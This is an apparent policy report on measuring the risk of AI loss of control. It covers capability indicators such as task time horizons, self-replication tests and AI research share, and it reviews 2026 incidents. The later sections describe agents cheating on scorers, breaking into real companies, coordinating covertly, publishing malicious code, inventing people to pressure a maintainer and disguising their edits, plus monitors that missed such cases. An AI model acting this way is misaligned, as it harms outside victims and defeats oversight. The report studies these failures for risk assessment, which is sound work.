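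The second and third figures must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Otherwise the official would count the same obstacle twice. For instance, if an agent has got past its access limits, the hospital's security is probably weak, so the next step is more likely than it would be at an average hospital.

The 0.6% estimate is much less precise than it looks. If each input could be off by a factor of two, the result could be anywhere from 0.075% to 4.8%, which covers scores 1 to 3. If each could be off by a factor of three, the range is about 0.02% to 16%, or scores 1 to 4. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but an official who underestimates the risk from agents at one step will probably underestimate it at the others.

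The estimate also depends on how many steps the official divides the scenario into. With six steps and none given a probability above 50%, it cannot exceed 1.6%, however dangerous the agent is. The 0.6% also covers only one route to the emergency, so the total risk is higher if other routes exist.

Whether officials class the risk as malicious could change its score, because that determines the period over which they assess its likelihood. If the risk is the same every year, a 1.2% chance over five years is about a 0.5% chance over two, which scores 2 instead of 3.

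Giving a range and the reasons for it would be more honest than giving a single figure. Still, breaking the scenario into steps shows officials what they could find out. The third step, for example, depends largely on backups, which hospitals can test now without knowing anything about future AI models.

### Judging likelihood without past cases

A few years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. Even if a disaster had a 20% chance of happening each year, three years would pass without one about half the time.

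Officials who assess the risk of terrorism already face a similar problem. They weigh attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of likely targets, and turn the result into a percentage. These factors resemble the propensity, capability and opportunity required for active loss of control, so the method could be useful for AI. However, researchers still struggle to measure what a model tends to do, whereas intelligence agencies have long experience of judging what people intend.

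Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting judgements. Typically, experts give their estimates separately, with a range for each, then compare their reasons and revise. The organisers can include questions with known answers to see who is overconfident. In the hospital example, two experts might agree about the agent but give very different estimates of the chance that the hospitals could restore their systems. They could then look at the backups instead of arguing about AI in general.

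Asking experts for their judgement cannot supply knowledge they lack. They disagree so widely about serious loss of control that an average of their answers might match almost nobody's opinion. In the toolkit, the UK government advises project teams to combine expert judgement with experiments, analysis of the model and whatever records exist.

Near misses are the closest thing to a record of past cases. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, described incidents over the summer in which agents reached real systems that their operators had not meant them to reach. These incidents are direct evidence that something like the first step in the hospital example can happen, but much weaker evidence about the later steps.

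Officials can also infer only a limited amount from the incidents because all of them arose in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. But the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions, so a hospital that meets the standard is not necessarily safe.

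To judge risk from a count of near misses, officials also need to know how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Ten near misses would be alarming in a thousand tasks but might be reassuring in a billion. Officials also need organisations to report their failures, and in October the Cabinet Office promised to look at how near misses could be identified and reported.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, makes a similar proposal. It recommends a US database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others report safety problems confidentially. CSIS considers this the cheapest of its four recommendations, and the other three depend on it.

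### Pricing imaginary disasters

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government ask insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government created a programme to share the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate their losses from it.

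In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware hits a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash, the kinds of buildings affected and how quickly the cloud service returns. Insurers then calculate property damage, business losses and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each pay. An earlier exercise modelled an attack on nuclear power plants, with losses of more than $240 billion.

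The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and more than 700 insurers took part in 2017. Insurers' staff estimate losses for a living, and most AI war games lack people with that skill. Carpenter and colleagues expect that repeating the exercise would build expertise and reveal precautions that governments could take. For a British AI scenario, insurers' estimates could help officials decide whether to put the economic damage in the billions or the tens of billions.

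Insurers would not help estimate likelihood, because the Treasury asks what an attack would cost if it happened, not how probable it is. This weakens the claim that the discipline of underwriting would play down the least plausible catastrophes. An insurer that only has to estimate a scenario's cost has no reason to judge whether the scenario is plausible, so that judgement stays with the officials who wrote it. Insurers would also leave out harms that nobody insures, such as a government's dependence on a system it cannot switch off.

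The terrorism programme may not transfer easily. FDD, an American think tank, pointed out in a public comment on cyber insurance (2026) that the programme was set up because insurers had stopped covering terrorism. Cyber insurers still sell policies, and their problem is that one event could hit many customers at once.

Insurers often doubt that they can cover large AI losses because they lack reliable data on incidents, according to EconoFact. A fault in a widely used model could also affect thousands of customers at once. Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters might be global and set off further disasters. A trial with one scenario would still be worthwhile because it would cost little, as long as officials treated the results only as estimates of damage.

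### Should the AI Risk Register be public?

The UK government promised in February 2024 to publish the AI Risk Register. When an MP then asked how many risks it contained, the government gave no number but promised that publication would "commence from Spring 2024", according to UK Parliament's records. The promise became vaguer after the July election, and in December Lord Vallance gave peers neither a publication date nor a reason for the delay.

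No edition appears to have been published since then. The number of entries, the scenarios, their scores and their owners remain unknown to the public.

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed entry could show criminals or hostile states where defences are weak. Developers might share less with AISI if their information could end up in a public document. Readers could also mistake a published score for a measurement when it is a guess.

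The UK government already publishes risk assessments that involve classified material. The National Risk Register is based directly on a classified document, and officials protect the most sensitive risks by grouping them and publishing an average score. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* was classified in January 2025 and public six months later. The UK Health Security Agency also set a precedent for a specialist register with its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which it published to give more detail on health risks than the national register does.

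In the foreword to the UK's 2023 National Risk Register, a minister wrote that the country needed to be "more open than ever about the risks we face" because government could not tackle them alone. This applies strongly to AI, because much of the relevant knowledge is in companies, universities and hospital IT departments, whose staff can correct the government's estimates only if they can see them.

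The government could publish each scenario separately, with a range for its likelihood, the main reasons for that range and the department responsible. An average score would be little use because it would hide the difference between, say, loss of control and AI-enabled fraud. Outside experts could challenge the published assumptions, and a hospital manager could find out which department to call. The government could leave out specific weaknesses and anything developers had shared in confidence.

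## Which capabilities are tracked as signs of danger?

Tests of AI models supply most of the numbers that officials can use to judge the risk of autonomous harm. Researchers test whether a model has an ability that the harm would require, then repeat the test on each new model to see how fast the ability is growing. The four kinds of test with published results measure the length of task a model can finish alone, the skills it would need to copy itself, the share of AI research that AI does, and how often agents break rules.

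### From a test to an indicator

An evaluation is a set of tasks that researchers give a model to find out what it can do or tends to do. It becomes an indicator when they repeat it on successive models and track how the result changes.

Researchers start with a harm and identify the skills an AI agent would need to cause it. In the hypothetical hospital example, the agent would first have to break into systems outside its task, which requires skill at finding security weaknesses. Researchers then build tasks that a model can complete only by using that skill, such as breaking into a practice computer. They test successive models on the same tasks and plot the scores against release dates.

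Scores from older and newer models are comparable only if the test conditions stay the same. If a newer model gets more time or better tools, its higher score may come from the extra help. The tasks also have to stay out of training data, because a model that had seen the answers could score well without having the skill.

An indicator must also change before the harm becomes possible. A test gives no warning if every model fails it until one causes a disaster, or if every model passes it. Testers therefore need tasks of varying difficulty and have to keep adding harder ones.

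### How long a task can a model finish alone?

The usual measure of autonomy is the "time horizon", which comes from the evaluation group METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long humans typically take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

Time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people an hour in a few minutes. It may also fail at some things people do quickly and succeed at others they find hard.

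Success rates generally fall as tasks get longer, so a model's time horizon depends on the success rate researchers require. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks, its horizon is one hour at an 80% success rate and four hours at 50%. A headline that leaves out the percentage could refer to either.

How reliable an agent must be to cause harm depends on whether the harm requires a series of successes or only one. If each attempt is independent, an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of ten tasks would complete all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A model that is too unreliable to employ can therefore still cause harm that requires only one success.

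AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, applied this method to cyber security. Each task required a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a small practice system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It estimated that, within this limit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

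In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. AISI calculated a similar rate from METR's results on software tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a third estimate from the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals to test models on offensive cyber tasks.

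| Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Cyber since late 2024, AISI's revised estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Offensive cyber since 2024, Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Software since late 2024, from METR's results | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The three recent estimates come from different sets of tasks, so the overall finding of rapid growth is more convincing than any single figure. But all three groups compare models with human completion times, so a flaw in that approach would affect them all. The AISI estimate also depends on only a few models, although leaving out any one of them still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

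Two models then exceeded the trend. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at February's rate. Mythos Preview did it within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time, so this comparison probably exaggerates the jump. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

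The test's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and when AISI removes the token limit, models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Longer tasks would help, but evaluators must first pay people to do them and record how long they take. METR (2026) had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set, and estimated the times for the rest.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. In its May results, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts. It completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. These networks had no defenders, and the model started with access to them. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested earlier had not finished the second range, so a result can go out of date even when the model's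 name stays the same.

By December the institute had a harder cyber range. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it, although nobody had deliberately planted a way in and the network's design had passed a security review. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is evidence of what the models can do, but not of what they would do for an ordinary customer.

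Predicting a date for serious harm from these trends requires further assumptions. However, the trends are fast enough that an official who last checked a year ago would have a badly outdated idea of what agents can do.

### Could a model copy itself?

Self-replication means that a model copies itself to computers outside its operators' control and keeps running there. It would make a loss of control much harder to reverse, because switching off one copy would leave the others running.

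Testing the whole process on the real internet would be reckless, so AISI divided it into parts. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, contains 86 tasks in 20 families. They cover four abilities:

- obtaining resources such as money and computing power
- taking a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- getting the copy to run on other computers
- keeping it running for a long time.

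The AI Security Institute ran the tests in a sealed environment and simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible. One group of tasks checks whether an agent can make a copy of itself that can also copy itself.

The researchers tested five frontier models and concluded that none was a credible threat. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights protected by simple security. They struggled with the identity checks that banks and similar businesses use, and they could not reliably set up agents that would last. The researchers added that the models were improving rapidly.

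Knowing which tasks a model fails is more useful to a monitor than knowing its average score. A model that passes 19 of 20 task families may still be unable to replicate itself if the one it fails is essential. If a later model passes that family too, the average rises by only five percentage points, but the risk may rise much more. Monitors should therefore plot the weakest essential skill separately.

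The failures also suggest that governments could act through the identity checks that stopped these models. Banks and cloud companies run these checks and can strengthen them without cooperation from AI developers.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the institute's first public account of trends across its tests. The report's autonomy tests covered the skills that come before self-replication, simplified versions of self-replication and simplified AI research. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* identified fast increases in self-replication as one of the main findings.

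Little has been published for 2026. TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page, which tracks published scores, still lists 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and hasn't been updated in 13 months. AISI may have newer unpublished results, but until it releases any, people outside government are judging an ability that is changing quickly by a model several generations old.

In a 2026 experiment, AI agents tried to replicate themselves by hacking, according to the website Live in the Future. Critics objected that the targets were weak, whereas organisations protect machines with expensive AI chips far better. That is a good objection to treating the experiment as a forecast, but a weaker one to using it as an indicator. An agent that can't replicate across weak targets can't do it across strong ones, so any improvement would appear first in tests on weak targets.

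Stronger evidence came from METR's study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that agents working in these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Such agents might not need to rent computers or pass an identity check, because they would already be working on their developer's machines. A model that fails the hardest parts of *RepliBench* could therefore still escape supervision within a company.

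### How much AI research does AI do?

Research ability is a less direct danger than the ability to break into computers. It matters because AI that speeds up AI research makes the other indicators rise faster and gives officials less time to respond. If AI does most of the research, the researchers may also understand less about the systems they release.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed three measures that AI developers could report: the share of research done by AI, the oversight of agents, and the use of computing power. Anthropic also published its own results.

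IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its own research. The company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its July 2026 work records and internal messages, and sorted them into categories. Its AI model, Claude, then examined how staff carried out each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude rated the AI's contribution on a scale from 0, for no AI, to 5, for work AI does without human involvement.

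By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Using Claude to rate Claude is a weakness because the ratings could be too generous or too harsh. The rise since February is more informative than the exact level, because a constant bias would affect both months. But if Anthropic starts using a newer Claude as the judge, some of the next change in the ratings could come from switching judges. Counting tasks also doesn't show which ones matter most, and the 74% that Claude does not lead could include the decisions that determine how good the next model is.

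A monitor would therefore also want to know whether research has sped up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR sent a team to examine internal data at the company. The team spent 11 weeks there and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

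Lorica reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Outsiders can't resolve the uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

The finding still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, had expected fast progress and was not surprised.

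At the time, most of the gain came from AI helping human researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life".

One reason might be that AI lacked judgement about which research to do. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

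Lorica points out that much of the evidence for the acceleration came from tasks with clear answers. Developers can train models more easily on tasks that a computer can check, so AI may take over the measurable parts of research well before the rest.

When models improve faster, governments have to update their risk assessments more often to keep them equally current. If the pace doubles, an assessment they update every year becomes as outdated as one they used to update every two years.

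### How often do agents break the rules?

The three measures so far concern what models can do. Researchers also measure what models tend to do, by giving agents tasks they could finish by cheating and counting how often they cheat. They call it "reward hacking" when an agent cheats to get a good score without doing the intended work.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison for developers and customers that includes a test of whether AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. For example, one agent that had to free up space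 in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The table shows results for some of the 20 models. Several of these results come from the fuller list in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
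|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The Google models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's maker is a poor guide to how it behaves. An organisation that swaps one model for another from the same company could greatly increase its exposure without noticing.

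A low rate can also produce many incidents. At 0.8%, a million similar tasks would include 8,000 cases of cheating. Real work probably creates fewer incentives to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, and most cheating does little damage. Cheating is still worth monitoring because, according to InternetUA, Anthropic's research found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to show more serious misaligned behaviour.

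The British government's AISI also runs such tests. In July 2026 it found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cyber tasks and that most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber evaluations before the model's release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions against outside targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Nothing real was at risk because another AI model simulated everything GPT-6 Astra did. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such actions.

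OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, then had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have improved the model in between, or the same model may behave well on office tasks and badly in a cyber evaluation. An official who relied on either test alone could reach the wrong conclusion, so a propensity indicator has to cover situations like those that cause concern.

Most of these tests evaluate one agent at a time, which may underestimate the problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated.

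Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The behaviour also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had not. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid's experiments varied only what the agents saw, so they are good evidence that exposure caused the difference. An agent's score when tested alone may therefore not predict how it will behave in a team, which is how companies increasingly use agents. A monitor could ask testers to test agents both alone and in teams and report the difference in results.

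### How far can the readings be trusted?

A test shows what a model did in artificial conditions. AISI's early ranges had no defenders, which makes a model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-protected hospital. The token limit makes a model look less dangerous. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in the ranges, 40 times the limit in its task-length test, but thought that more would probably improve results.

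The token limit illustrates a general problem with elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. A model may fail because it lacks an ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, weak tools or too little time. METR (2026) had ten business days to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. A criminal or a company could spend months finding better ways to use the same model. Testers should therefore treat a low score as the minimum a model can do, and report how much effort they put into elicitation.

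Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were recognising tests more often. A model that cheats only when it expects nobody to check would look safe in an obvious test. A simulation can also provoke actions that the model wouldn't take against a real company. More realistic tests reduce both errors, but they cost more and can cause harm if an agent escapes the test environment.

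Cheating also distorts measurements of capability. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden material that contained the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success would overstate the model's ability to do the task, but counting it as a failure could understate it, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. METR found that the estimated horizon depended heavily on this choice.

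Testers in the United States have the same problem. NIST, the government's standards agency, advises evaluators to consider loopholes in their tasks as models get better at solving problems. Reading the full record of a run can reveal cheating that doesn't show in the score, but it takes time, especially when an agent has worked for hours and produced a very long record.

Some of these errors make estimates too high and others make them too low, so officials can't correct for them by adding a margin. They can instead compare several tests with different weaknesses. The evidence that cyber ability is rising quickly is strong because models improved on short tasks, long tasks and whole networks, in tests by separate organisations. Evidence that a particular model won't misbehave usually comes from far fewer tests.

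Measurement is becoming harder as the models improve. This is one of the two main conclusions of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published a report on how well current oversight of AI systems would hold up as capabilities advance, and what could weaken it.

Opportunity, the third condition for active loss of control, also has no comparable public indicator. The published tests don't measure how many agents can change hospital systems or move money, so none of the four indicators would change if that number doubled.

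### What happens when capability stops being the safeguard?

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models, and METR reviews them. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that the part of an earlier report on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research.

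Some low estimates of risk depend on models lacking certain skills. In 2025 *RepliBench* found that the five models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, because they struggled with some of the skills required. That conclusion would no longer hold once a later model had those skills. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the earlier pace, this could happen sooner than past progress suggests.

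Once models are capable of causing autonomous harm, the case for safety would have to depend on what they tend to do and on whether safeguards would stop them. The evidence on both is weaker than the evidence on capability. Models may already be capable of the smallest version of this harm, since METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability to start a minimal rogue deployment.

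Anthropic has published figures about its safeguards. According to IT之家, one system checks what agents are about to do, and it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or at least 20,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of completed work each week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. These figures show the large scale of the monitoring but not how many harmful actions it missed, which a government would most want to know.

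Anthropic could estimate that figure by having testers try to get harmful actions past the monitors and counting how many succeed. The result would depend on how inventive the testers were.

A monitor should therefore record the reason for each assessment as well as the result. A rating of low risk should be reviewed whenever a capability indicator rises if it was given because the model can't do the task, or when a safeguard fails if it was given because the safeguards work. Officials should also ask developers now what evidence they will offer once their models are capable enough to cause serious harm, because building that evidence could take longer than building the next model. In Britain, AISI is best placed to ask, and its staff have the security clearances to read what companies won't publish, but no law requires developers to answer.

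## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during cyber security tests, without being told to. Most earlier evidence about autonomous harm came from simulations, but these agents reached real computers and victims. People who have studied the incidents disagree about whether to blame the tests or the models.

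### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a practice program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access.

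Many of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate from ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked in the specified way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents given these tasks rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

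On 8 July, one agent left a request for help in an internal service that the agents shared. Others answered it, and the agents began using the service as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks to gather information for the others.

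On 11 July agents from the board broke into Hugging Face, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran programs on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. They had already taken over a system that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was renting. From 13 July agents also attacked OpenAI's research computers, and they eventually gained full control of one cluster of machines. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data.

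The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score. They had worked out the correct flags within hours of setting up the board, but they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the ones they already had.

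Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

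The evidence for the scale of the attack is stronger than for the motive. Three investigators, two from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' work. Most records were too long to read in full, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on that model, and METR could not rule out that some of its analysis was misleading. The rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so METR could not try to reproduce the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and to search training data for similar cases.

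### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents from a review of 141,006 test runs, and the company later found a fourth. In all four, a model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional organisation's computers. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it with access.

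- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter more of that company's systems.
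- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task.

In the third case, the model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the record of the incident, it carried on attacking in most of the new runs.

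### AISI's own test

In late July, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and deliberately allowed internet access, both normal practice in its cyber tests at the time. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

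In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which is software that volunteers and companies maintain in public. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

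AISI found no resulting harm. It admitted, however, that in several cases the attack failed narrowly, and only because a person was careful.

### How long did it take anyone to notice?

| What happened | When it began | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents left messages for each other | 12 May | An OpenAI team saw some of it in late May |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI's security team from 19 July |
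| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August |
| AISI's agents acted against outsiders | 25 July | AISI, 28 July |

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents before the break-in. On 4 July the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. Security staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service, incidentally wiping an earlier message board. But the people leading this work did not know what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

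OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but did not run it on this test. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Anthropic's first disclosure covered three organisations. The company reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A government that relied on victims' reports would have missed both cases. AISI responded faster. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

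### What the British government concluded

In his September statement on these incidents in testing and development, Narayan said that monitoring and the practices the NCSC already recommends would almost certainly have prevented them. He also said that the organisations affected had met their cyber security standards, which seems to conflict with his first claim.

Both claims can be true, because testers can prevent an incident by containing an agent, even when a victim's ordinary defences would not stop it. Anthropic's models had got into victims' systems through basic weaknesses such as weak passwords, and meeting a standard evidently did not guarantee that an organisation had fixed them.

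The claim about prevention is strongest for the Anthropic and AISI incidents, where internet access was open. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a service the company had tested. Stricter isolation and monitoring would probably still have stopped them, provided that someone acted on the alarm. Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old records, those that review a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's written statement that its targets were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen did catch such behaviour.

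Narayan promised to consider stronger protections for autonomous AI in the government's cyber security framework, and said the government was funding a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

### Were the tests at fault, or the models?

One explanation is that testers failed to contain powerful models. Anthropic took this view in July, calling its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, called the usual way of running such tests "indefensible". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the test supply chain, because one outside partner built all four of Anthropic's faulty environments.

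If poor containment fully explained the incidents, they should stop once testers isolate and watch their agents properly, and different models should behave similarly in the same faulty environment. The first prediction has some support. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT.

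AISI's results count against the second prediction. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These numbers are small, but the environment alone can't easily explain the difference between models.

Anthropic has since changed its view and now describes the incidents as misalignment of two kinds: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness. Its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, then let the model continue. The model acknowledged that harm was more likely but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

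Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In simulated copies of AISI's test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. If these incidents were early cases of loss of control, later ones will probably last longer and be harder to stop, with agents hiding from people and pursuing goals beyond their tasks.

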